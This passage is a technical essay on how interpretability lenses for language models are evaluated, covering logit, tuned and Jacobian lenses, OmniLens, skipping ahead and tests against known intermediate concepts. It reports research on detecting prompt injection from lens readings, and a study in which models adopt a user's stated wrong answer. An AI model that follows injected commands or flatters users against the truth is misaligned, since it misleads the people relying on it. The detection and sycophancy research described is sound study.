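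*Bias* is the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the lens's, each averaged over the whole sample. Belrose and colleagues care about bias because they want to read the sequence of layers as a belief that changes with new evidence, and a rational belief shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Someone who knew which tokens the logit lens underrates at layer 10 could predict that their probabilities would rise, on average, by the final output. But low bias is a weak requirement, because a lens that always returned the model's average distribution, regardless of the hidden state, would have no bias.

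### The tuned lens tests of 2023

Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses for models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and evaluated them on 16.4 million tokens of separate text. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. It also removed most of the bias they had found in the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

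Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the perplexity test on Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. The tuned lens again had lower perplexity at every layer. But in the earliest layers of a Mamba model, it returned the input tokens. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

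The tuned lens's advantage in these comparisons is unsurprising, since its training minimises nearly the same quantity. The transfer tests are more informative because they apply a lens to layers it wasn't trained on. In Pythia 12B, a lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small increase in error. The increase tended to be larger between layers whose hidden states varied in less similar ways (the rank correlation between similarity and added error was −0.78), as one would expect if the coordinates drift gradually through the network.

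Belrose and colleagues also applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether lens readings could reveal *prompt injection*, an attack in which text from an untrusted source contains a command to ignore the model's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine datasets, with and without an instruction to print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability the lens assigned to each answer option at every layer, and fitted standard outlier detectors to the records from normal prompts. One detector, which compares each record with its nearest neighbours, reached an AUROC of 1.00 on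 five of the datasets. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With logit lens readings, the same detector scored between 0.61 and 1.00 on those five datasets.

However, a baseline that decodes no words also scored 1.00 on all five. It measures how far a middle-layer state lies from the states that normal prompts produce. The tuned lens beat this baseline on only one dataset, by 0.81 to 0.57, and clearly lost to it on two others. The readings evidently carry information about the attack, but detecting an attack doesn't require knowing what any state means, so the detection results don't show that the decoded words are right. Apart from some causal experiments, all the evidence in the 2023 paper is about prediction in this sense.

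### OmniLens and the 70-billion-parameter model

The 482 lenses that Pettyjohn and colleagues fitted in August 2026 use the same training target on a much larger scale. Their system, OmniLens, reads six points in each of the 80 layers of LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering the attention module and the perceptron as well as the residual stream, plus one point at each end of the network. Full matrices at all these points would need about 32 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model has. OmniLens instead writes each matrix as the identity plus a product of two thin matrices:

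$$A_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,U_\ell V_\ell$$

For hidden states of dimension $d$, $U_\ell$ is $d \times r$, $V_\ell$ is $r \times d$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With rank $r = 64$, the whole set has about half a billion parameters.

Pettyjohn and colleagues chose this rank based on an experiment on GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model. The table shows KL divergence in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), averaged over GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

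| Lens | Parameters, relative to full rank | KL divergence from the model | Top-1 agreement with the full-rank lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 100% | 0.543 | 100% |
| Rank 1 | 0.3% | 1.037 | 47% |
| Rank 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 | 57% |
| Rank 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 | 70% |
| Rank 384 | 100% | 0.539 | 79% |

Beyond rank 64, the divergence falls only slowly. But the full-rank and rank-384 lenses, which have the same number of parameters and match the model's output equally well, rank different tokens first at about one position in five. Many of these disagreements may be near-ties, especially in early layers, where no token stands out. Even so, two lenses can be equally good by the standard criterion and give different top tokens for the same state.

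Something similar happens when researchers use a lens to estimate when a model reaches its answer. They usually measure *prediction depth*, the layer after which the lens's top token stops changing. On LLaMA-3-8B, a full-rank lens trained on the exact KL divergence put this point four to five layers earlier, on average, than low-rank lenses trained on approximations that take less compute. So a claim that the model "decides at layer 20" depends partly on which lens was used.

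Pettyjohn and colleagues also repeated the prompt-injection test in OmniLens, using the five datasets on which the tuned lens had done so well and five harder ones. On LLaMA-3-8B, the logit lens averaged 0.995 on the easier five, almost the same as the full-rank tuned lens (0.997), and was slightly ahead over all ten (0.920 against 0.898). On the 70B model, OmniLens was ahead of the logit lens over all ten (0.889 against 0.862). They think the large gap in the 2023 results was specific to Pythia. Training a lens to match the output doesn't seem to make it reliably better at this task.

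Their toxicity experiment tests whether the places where a lens shows a behaviour are also the best places to change it. They ran models on toxic prompts and counted the toxic words among the top 50 tokens that the lens returned. Then they subtracted a direction associated with toxic words from different components and measured the toxicity of the generated text. In LLaMA-3-8B, the lens showed the least toxicity in the perceptrons' outputs, but changing those outputs made the ​text less toxic than changing any other component did, reducing toxicity by 34%. The lens showed a lot of toxicity in the perceptrons' inputs, but changing them made the text more toxic.

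Across the six kinds of component, the rank correlation between visible toxicity and the effect of intervening was −0.43. With only six points, a correlation this size could easily be due to chance, so the reversals in particular components are better evidence than the overall trend. The best target also differed between models. Changing the inputs to attention worked best in GPT-2 but did almost nothing in LLaMA-3-8B. In the 70B model, Pettyjohn and colleagues intervened only on attention heads (the parallel units within an attention module), and removing the heads they had flagged with the lens had little effect.

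### When the final output is the right standard

The final output has practical advantages over the criteria psychologists use. It exists for every token of any text, needs no human labels, and can be computed exactly. Two psychiatrists may disagree about the same patient, but two laboratories that run the same model on the same text get the same target, up to rounding.

There is also a theoretical argument, which is that layers refine a running guess. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the prediction error if the model stopped at state $h$ and translated it directly into words. To a first approximation, the error at the end is the error at layer $\ell$ plus a contribution from each later update:

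$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{j \ge \ell} \Big\langle F_j(h_j),\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} \Big\rangle$$

Each term in the sum is negative when the update points towards lower error, so training should favour such updates. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 6.9B, updates pointed this way at least 95% of the time at every layer. They also removed one layer at a time and found that only removing the first changed the model's perplexity much. If all the layers refine the same prediction, it makes sense to compare an early version of it with the final one.

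Every layer refines the current guess, but this could be a small part of what the layer does. The cosine similarity between the updates and the downhill direction was far above chance, but it never exceeded 0.05, so over 99% of an update's squared length lies in directions that have no first-order effect on the error of stopping at that layer.

Top-1 agreement is enough for some purposes, such as *early exit*, which saves computation by stopping at a middle layer whenever its prediction is already good enough. An engineer using early exit needs to know how often the early prediction equals the final one, which is exactly what top-1 agreement measures.

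*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement with the final output using tuned lenses on four open models. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that token first became the lens's top prediction at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the final one for function words and punctuation as for content words. Stopping early would therefore save more computation on some tokens than on others.

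The final output is equally suitable for forecasting, for example if a monitor has to flag an answer before the model gives it. Prediction depth also seems to be related to how hard a question is. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia 12B tended to learn questions with greater prediction depth later in training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across eleven datasets. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight of them. These correlations are better evidence than a low KL divergence, because the lens's training doesn't use information about when the model learned an answer.

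### What a good score cannot certify

At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output formula, so it would agree perfectly with the output even if its readings at every other layer were wrong. Good agreement just below the last layer is also weak evidence for the lens, since few updates remain and removing any one of them changes little. A plot in which the lens converges smoothly on the output is therefore little evidence that its readings at earlier layers are accurate.

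The score could be informative in the middle layers, but it is ambiguous there. If the KL divergence between a lens's output at layer 15 and the final output is 3 bits, the lens may be misreading the state, or it may be correctly reading a state in which the model hasn't yet worked out its answer. Training the lens to reduce the divergence removes some misreadings, but it would also penalise a correct reading of such a state.

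One can write down the reading that this training aims for. If $P$ is the model's final distribution, the lens that minimises the average KL divergence from it returns, for any state $h$,

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,P \mid h_\ell = h\,]$$

This is the average of the model's final outputs over all the contexts that lead to that state. The documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software similarly describes the result as the best prediction one can make from the model's state at that layer.

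How close a lens gets to this ideal depends on how powerful it is. A large enough decoder could do much of the model's remaining computation itself, and would then agree with the final output even at early layers. Restricting the lens to a single matrix prevents this, but the score still depends on which matrix is used, and ranges from 0.539 to 1.037 nats on the same model. Probes have the same problem, and Barez and colleagues describe one response, which is to treat a property as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

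The deeper problem is that evaluating a tuned lens by its KL divergence from the output is circular, because the lens was trained to minimise that divergence. Testing on new text rules out mere memorisation of the training examples, but it doesn't remove the circularity. Researchers could train the same kind of matrix to predict the previous token instead, and it might also do well on new text. That would show that the state carries information about the previous token, but not that the layer is computing the previous token.

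*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, justifies its tuned lens on the grounds that KL training keeps the lens close to the model's final decisions and so stops it from learning irrelevant information. This is reasonable if the final decision is what we want to study. Otherwise it assumes what it should show, that information missing from the final decision is irrelevant.

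Ranking lenses by their agreement with the final output has the same problem. Only the tuned lens is trained to match that output, and the Jacobian lens matches it poorly. The top-ranked lens is the best predictor of the output, but it may not be the best guide to what the middle layers contain.

Gupta and colleagues found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top tokens were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them. To check that the lens wasn't creating the pattern, they trained a second lens in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. They also found that the average probability the lens gave to each word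 matched the final layer's.

These checks make it less likely that the lens trained too much on common words. But when a layer contains little information about the final output, the lens minimizes KL divergence by returning roughly how common each word is. The same readings would therefore appear even if the early layers contained no guess about the next word. The matching averages don't rule this out, since a lens that always returned word frequencies would also pass that check.

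Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues avoids this circularity because its outcome doesn't depend on the lens. They copied hidden states from a sentiment task into a run on a multiple-choice question, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which the model began to answer with a sentiment word. In three of the four models, this was close to the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked the valid answers highest. The two layers were further apart in Llama3-8B, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral" highly when the only options were "positive" and "negative".

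Agreement with the output also leaves most of the hidden state untested. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything about the scene, including the colours and materials of objects that the question never mentioned. A lens could match the model's "Yes" or "No" perfectly and reveal nothing about those objects.

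A lens's disagreement with the final output is sometimes informative. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts with wrongly answered examples followed by a new question. The models' final answers were no better than chance, but tuned lens readings from an earlier layer were more accurate. A lens that agreed with the output at every layer would not have shown this difference.

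## How a lens can match the output and miss the step before it

A tuned lens scores better if it returns *8* at a layer where the model has only reached *spider*, so it learns to use anything in the state that tends to accompany the answer, whether or not the model has computed the answer yet. Gurnee and colleagues call this *skipping ahead*. They found that the tuned lens tended to show the output early and leave out the intermediate step on prompts where that step was unstated.

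Better training wouldn't help, since a perfectly trained lens returns the average output for each state. If the model outputs *8* in almost every context that leads to a state, the lens should return *8*.

### A worked example

Suppose that a middle-layer state consists of two numbers, each either 0 or 1. The first, $s$, is 1 when the model has identified a spider. The second, $q$, is 1 when the text asks how many legs something has. The later layers turn them into scores for two words:

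$$\text{score}(8) = s\,q \qquad\qquad \text{score}(\textit{spider}) = s\,(1-q)$$

This model outputs "8" if someone has asked about a spider's legs ($q = 1$), and "spider" if it has identified a spider ($s = 1$) and nobody has asked ($q = 0$). In 10% of the corpus $(s, q)$ is (1, 1), and in the rest it is (0, 0).

A lens fitted by least squares can stand in for the tuned lens. It predicts each word's score from a weighted sum of $s$ and $q$ plus a constant. Both scores are 0 at (0, 0), so both constants are 0. At (1, 1), the score is 1 for "8" and 0 for "spider", so the two weights for "8" must add up to 1 and those for "spider" to 0. This lens makes no errors on the corpus. On the web-spinning prompt, where the state is (1, 1), it gives 1 for "8" and 0 for "spider", even though half of the state only records the spider.

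For the Jacobian lens, the stand-in uses average derivatives as its weights. The derivatives of the "8" score with respect to $s$ and $q$ are $q$ and $s$, which both average 0.1 over the corpus. The derivatives of the "spider" score are $1-q$ and $-s$, which average 0.9 and −0.1. At (1, 1) the lens therefore reads

$$\text{"8"}: 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \text{"spider"}: 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

This lens puts "spider" first because most of the corpus contains no question about legs, and in that text a larger $s$ would make the model more likely to say "spider". By the standard criterion, this is the worse lens because it gets the top word wrong.

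A second model could compute "8" from the question alone, so that its score for "8" is $q$. It might have learned this shortcut because every question about legs in the corpus concerns a spider. Its states and outputs are the same as the first model's on every text in the corpus. Any lens fitted to pairs of states and outputs will therefore be the same for both models, however flexible it is and whatever loss function it is trained with.

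| Readings at (1, 1) | "8" | "spider" |
|---|---|---|
| Output of either model | 1 | 0 |
| Least-squares lens, either model | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged-derivative lens, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Averaged-derivative lens, second model | 1 | 0.8 |

The averaged-derivative lens can distinguish the two models because a derivative depends on how the model would respond to states slightly different from those in the corpus. But it still gives 0.8 for "spider" in the second model, which doesn't use $s$ to get its answer. That value is correct as a description of the model's disposition, since a larger $s$ would usually push this model towards saying "spider" too, but it is false as a description of how the model arrived at "8".

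### What the example depends on

The averaged-derivative lens succeeds here partly because questions about spiders' legs are rare. If these questions made up a share $p$ of the corpus, the lens would give "8" a score of $2p$ and "spider" a score of $1-2p$. It would then rank "8" first as well if $p$ were above a quarter. Any particular question is rare in ordinary text, which probably helps the real J-lens.

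The least-squares lens skips ahead because $s$ and $q$ always occur together. Suppose instead that they are independent and each still equals 1 in 10% of the corpus, so both equal 1 in only 1% of it. At (1, 1), least squares then gives 0.19 for "8" and 0.81 for "spider", almost the same as the other lens. This matches the output badly, but the state is too rare to affect the fit much. So a fitted lens skips ahead when the intermediate concept and the rest of what the answer needs usually occur together, as they do in questions that people often ask.

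Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a more general condition under which the two approaches coincide. Let $f$ be the map from a hidden state $h$ to the final-layer states it leads to, and $J_f$ its Jacobian. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

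The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope that least squares would find. If the states were Gaussian, averaging derivatives would therefore give the same matrix as fitting to the same target. This result does not apply to the example because its corpus has only two isolated states, a distribution far from Gaussian.

Real hidden states aren't Gaussian either. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that a few activations in a transformer are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this by deriving a formula for the gap that non-Gaussian states create, and they found that the gap shrinks towards the last layer in the open model Qwen3-8B. The two lenses also have different targets, since the J-lens averages effects on all later positions while the tuned lens predicts only the next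 token. The Gaussian result is therefore a reason not to assume that derivatives must reveal more than a fit does, but it doesn't show that the two lenses are equivalent in real transformers.

Ostrow and colleagues also work out what an averaged Jacobian picks up. For a direction $v$ of length 1 in the residual stream, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J v\rVert = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

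$a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of the effect that remains after averaging over later token positions, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction of that remainder left after averaging over contexts. If a concept's effects differ greatly across contexts, they mostly cancel in the average. In the example, $s$ pushes towards "spider" in 90% of the corpus and towards "8" only when someone asks about legs, so the average keeps mostly the push towards "spider". The J-lens is likely to miss concepts that the model uses differently in every context, and averaging over more text would not recover them.

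### Three lenses on the same prompts

When Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses by their agreement with Sonnet 4.5's next-token distribution, the tuned lens did best at every depth. The J-lens did worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence from the output than even the logit lens. They call the J-lens's weaker agreement "a feature rather than a defect".

A bad next-token score is not by itself evidence for a lens, because a lens that returned random words would also come last. The case for the J-lens depends on two other comparisons that it won, one on finding intermediate concepts known in advance and one on changing the model's answers by intervening along lens directions. The ranking reverses on the next-token comparison, so a researcher who picked a lens by KL divergence alone would pick the one that did worst at finding intermediate concepts.

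However, better next-token prediction doesn't always come with worse recovery of intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen3-8B from only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives. Intermediate concepts then appeared among the top ten tokens at about 22 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 19, and next-token prediction improved slightly. Leaving out each position's effect on its own output made both scores worse. Keeping only those same-position effects improved next-token prediction but made the recovery of concepts worse.

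Gurnee and colleagues illustrate skipping ahead by running all three lenses on the same six prompts. The answer to one prompt was *red*, which the model could reach by way of *Mars*. The J-lens returned *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The logit lens also found *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, but below 58% of the network's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returned *red* from 38% depth onwards.

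On a mental arithmetic prompt, the J-lens returned *arithmetic* and *math*, then the intermediate value *nine*, then *seven*. The logit lens returned the two numbers but not the earlier words. Given the amino acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens returned the next letter of the sequence, while the J-lens returned a coherent series of intermediate concepts. On a poem and on a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens returned whitespace. Whitespace may well have been the best prediction there, but it doesn't show what the model had computed about the poem or the face.

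Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens is "too good at its job". They think it uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then returns the most likely token of that kind. This would explain *red* at layer 38 if red is the most likely answer to a question about colour. The lens may instead have learned a specific association between Mars and red. Asking about a planet of a different colour would help distinguish the two explanations, since only the first predicts that the lens would still start with *red*.

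The intermediate steps *Mars* and *nine* did appear in the tuned lens's list at some layers, ranked below the predicted outputs, so someone who reads only the top token would overstate how much the lens has lost. Gurnee and colleagues chose the six prompts to illustrate the failures, so we can't estimate from them how often the lens skips ahead.

### An advantage that ignores the input

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicts the output much better than the logit lens does, but Gurnee and colleagues found that its learned matrix does little to translate those layers. The directions that the two lenses use for the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means that they point the same way. When they removed the tuned lens's learned offset, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readings fell to almost zero.

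Since the matrix $A_\ell$ is close to the identity in these layers, nearly all of the improvement comes from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same vector for every prompt. By design, the offset shifts every reading towards the model's average output, so the lens's better score in early layers is not evidence that it decodes those layers better. Measuring how much the state itself contributes would require comparing the lens with a constant prediction of the average output.

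### Next-token rank on GPT-2

One blogger, a self-described beginner, used the same criterion to conclude that the J-lens doesn't work on GPT-2 small or medium. The blogger ran 60 prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's output token at each layer. The logit lens ranked this token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The J-lens did better at the remaining layer, but the two were effectively tied there, with ranks of 221 and 220.

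The implementation looks sound. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched the measured effects of small perturbations. The small fitting sample probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor results. The blogger first fitted it on 30 sequences, compared with Gurnee and colleagues' thousand, but refitting it on 150 changed little. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens already beat the other lenses at finding intermediates when fitted on ten prompts. Leaving out the first 16 or 32 tokens of each sequence improved the blogger's J-lens's early-layer ranks up to twentyfold, but it still did worse everywhere.

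The result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. The blogger treated the result as a direct test of their claim that the J-lens corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. But a lens could correct for those changes perfectly and still rank the next token low if the state mostly represented something else. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so a correction has less room to improve on it.

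A second test, which is harder to dismiss, scored the lenses on the five tokens that followed. This should suit the J-lens because it averages over effects on later positions. In the small model, however, the J-lens did worse at every distance by about 8 to 9 nats, which corresponds to giving those tokens thousands of times less probability. This is some evidence against the J-lens as a predictor of GPT-2's next few tokens. But the result covers only one layer of the small model, and tokens in running text are largely commas and common words, which a lens can predict without using much information from the state.

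The blogger checked whether word frequency confounded the comparison. Both lenses end by adding the same token-specific constant to each token's score, and in a sample of 300,000 tokens this constant correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the correct token's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens, in a vocabulary of 50,257. Word frequency therefore accounts for most of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer, but it doesn't explain why the J-lens did worse.

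Another variant shows how easily a rank criterion can reward a useless lens. When the blogger set all but the largest 1% of the J-lens's matrix entries to zero, the resulting lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. Yet across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries mostly belonged to two dimensions of GPT-2's hidden state known for extreme values. The blogger recognised that the win was spurious. A lens that returned the same list of common words for every prompt would do well on this measure for the same reason that the tuned lens's offset lowers its KL divergence.

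None of this shows whether the J-lens finds intermediate steps in GPT-2, because the post includes no test for them. Such a test would need prompts that GPT-2 can answer and that have a known intermediate step, and a model that small may not answer many.

### When a middle layer is right and the output is wrong

Researchers sometimes want a lens to disagree with the output. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models a series of labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts, they consistently labelled each class with the name of another. They used the logit lens to see which label scored highest at each layer.

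Accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and incorrect examples. It then diverged at the *critical layers*, which for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fell between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Beyond them, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. With incorrect examples, GPT-J averaged 37.4% across 14 datasets when all its layers ran and 47.7% when the researchers switched off everything after layer 16. The gain was much smaller in GPT-NeoX, from 45.2% to 46.1%. With correct examples, stopping early lowered GPT-J's accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

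The logit lens needs little interpretation here because it switches off the later layers. Its accuracy at layer 16 is the accuracy of a real, shortened model, measured against the true labels rather than GPT-J's output. Halawi and colleagues also traced the errors to attention heads in late layers that copy labels from the earlier examples. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average.

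Belrose and colleagues got their BLOOM and GPT-Neo results by repeating this experiment with the tuned lens, whose correct answers are harder to interpret. The tuned lens is trained on ordinary text, where a series of consistently false labels is rare, so it returns what the model usually goes on to output from a similar intermediate state. When it gives the correct answer, it could be skipping ahead to that usual output on a prompt where the model went on to do something unusual. The logit lens gives better evidence for this purpose because it is not trained and so cannot learn the usual answer.

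*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) later made practical use of the effect by letting a model stop at a middle layer once it is confident enough. When the prompt contained harmful context, stopping early gave better accuracy than the full model on most of the datasets. With some confidence thresholds, this gain came without a significant loss of accuracy on helpful context.

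Other studies report correct answers in the middle layers on weaker evidence. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Llama-3.2-1B eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The logit lens favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 and never by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. But every test item in this measurement described a dog, so a lens that favoured "dog" at those layers regardless of the input would also score 100%.

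Liu replies that any such bias would affect the comparison prompts, which had balanced labels, just as much. This supports the difference between the two conditions, but not the claim that the middle layers hold the correct answer. The balanced prompts give a reason to doubt that claim, because they also scored almost 100% in the middle layers, yet the model's final score was 49% on a choice between two words. Halawi and colleagues guarded against this problem by counting a label in a two-way task as chosen only if its probability was above that label's own median for the dataset, so a constant preference for one word would not affect the result.

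*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than guessing among three options, but linear probes could recover the counts from early and middle layers, and components near the end of the network lowered the score of the correct number. Because the probes learned from labelled counts, their success shows that the states carry the information, but not that the model had already arrived at the answer.

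A model can also give a wrong answer without having favored the right one at any earlier layer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions after a user had stated a wrong opinion. Across seven models, the answer matched the user's opinion 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed no strong preference in the first ten layers, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. The correct answer was not strongly preferred at any layer, although it was when the same question came without an opinion. The opinion seems to have prevented the correct answer from forming, which left little for later layers to override, despite the paper's title.

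In all of these experiments, researchers know the true answer independently of the model. Without the true answer, a researcher who finds that the answer decoded from a middle layer differs from the output can't tell whether the layer held the right answer, the lens misread the layer, or the model hadn't finished computing its answer.

### What the tuned lens claims to read

Belrose and colleagues describe the tuned lens as a way to decode each hidden state into a *latent prediction* of the next token. They never claimed it would show intermediate steps. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise says that the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the J-lens describes how a state influences outputs. On this view, returning *red* early isn't an error, and it is unfair to judge the tuned lens or the J-lens by how well it does the other's task.

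This is a good defence of the tuned lens as a forecasting tool, but it is less convincing if "latent prediction" means that the model has already made the prediction at that layer. In the worked example, the fitted lens outputs "8" with full confidence from the state (1, 1), even though nothing in the model represents "8" until the later layers multiply $s$ by $q$.

Training a lens on the model's own output doesn't prevent this. It doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the whole network has learned, but it can still reward a lens at layer 10 for predicting what the network doesn't compute until layer 30.

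Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the directions that most influence the tuned lens's output also influence the model's. At one layer of Pythia 410M, the two kinds of influence had a rank correlation of 0.89. A lens that skips ahead could still pass this test, because it may rely on the right directions but decode them as the wrong word. In the example, the fitted lens can rely equally on $s$ and $q$, both of which the first model uses, and still label them "8".

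*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a newer lens with a different training target, the J++-lens, developed by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. The lens sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each. It then combines the eight matrices with weights chosen so that it returns known intermediate steps, such as *heart* when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. This training target removes the reward for skipping to the answer, but success on similar prompts is no longer independent evidence for the lens, just as a low KL divergence isn't for the tuned lens.

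## Checking against intermediate content known in advance

To test whether a lens shows what a middle layer contains, researchers need to know some of the contents beforehand. They can write prompts that a model should only be able to answer through a particular intermediate step, such as *spider* in the web-spinning prompt. They can also build or train a model so that they already know something about its internal state. Both approaches provide a reference answer but require substantial assumptions.

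### Six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they expected the model to compute a particular intermediate concept.

| Prompt set | Expected intermediate | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | A linking fact, such as *Mars* on the way to *red* | Modest |
| Association | An idea that the text suggests but doesn't name | Modest |
| Multilingual | An English word, such as *big*, on the way to an answer in Chinese | Substantial |
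| Order of operations | A partial result in a calculation | Substantial |
| Poetry | A word the model is planning to rhyme on | Substantial |
| Typo | The word that a misspelling stands for | Substantial |

For each prompt they picked one token position and looked for the concept in the lens's ranked list there, at every layer. Let $r_i$ be the best rank that intermediate $i$ reaches at any layer. The measure *pass@k* is the share of the $N$ intermediates that make the top $k$:

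$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{\#\{i : r_i \le k\}}{N}$$

To get a single score, they plotted pass@k against $\log k$, took the area under the curve, and scaled it so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If the curve runs from $k = 1$ to some maximum $K$, the area works out as approximately

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\Big)$$

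With $K = 1000$, for instance, an intermediate scores 1 if its best rank across layers is first, 0.67 if it is tenth, and 0.33 if it is hundredth. Falling from first to tenth lowers a lens's score as much as falling from tenth to hundredth.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored lowest of the three. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. The next token at the chosen position in those sets is a full stop or a line break, so that is what a lens trained to predict the next token should return.

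A test against known intermediates is harder to game than next-token rank. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a lens that did well on next-token rank by returning commas and spaces for every prompt. That lens would score close to zero on known intermediates, because they don't include commas or spaces.

### The replication on Qwen

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review the work before publication. Nanda repeated the tests with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, and reports the results in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). They built their J-lens from only 25 stretches of text and wrote new prompts suited to Qwen's abilities. Instead of pass@k they used the harmonic mean of the ranks, which also depends mostly on the intermediates that the lens ranks near the top. If a lens ranks one intermediate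 first and nine others around ten-thousandth, the harmonic mean is about 10.

The multilingual and typo results replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. The scores on the association prompts looked poor, but Nanda counts that result as a success. The new prompts allowed only one correct word each, and relevant words seemed to rank much higher than others when the team read through examples.

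That may well be right, but it changes the scoring rule after the results are in. A list of acceptable words written beforehand would have been more convincing. For poetry and arithmetic, the predictions may have failed because the lens is insensitive, because Qwen does not compute the expected step, or because the prompts were a poor test.

The multihop result at first looked weak but positive. Then the team found that changing the answer's direction in the hidden state always affected Qwen's output more than changing the intermediate's direction. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are linearly related. Given a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general representation of Frenchness with a representation of capital cities, and produce *Paris* without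 first representing *France* specifically. A lens could still return *France*, because Frenchness would also raise that word's score.

A model may need only one step for a prompt that would take a person two, and the readout can look the same whether the model takes one step or two. Telling these cases apart requires intervening on the hidden state.

### What pass@k leaves out

The multilingual set has a problem similar to the one with France and Paris. Nanda suspects that the vectors for an English word and its equivalent in another language point in similar directions, and that the English vectors may be somewhat longer. Longer vectors would give English words more extreme scores, and so more places near the top of the list. *Big* could then appear partly because its vector points in a similar direction to the Chinese answer's. Nanda still thinks Sonnet 4.5 probably represents these things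 in English by default.

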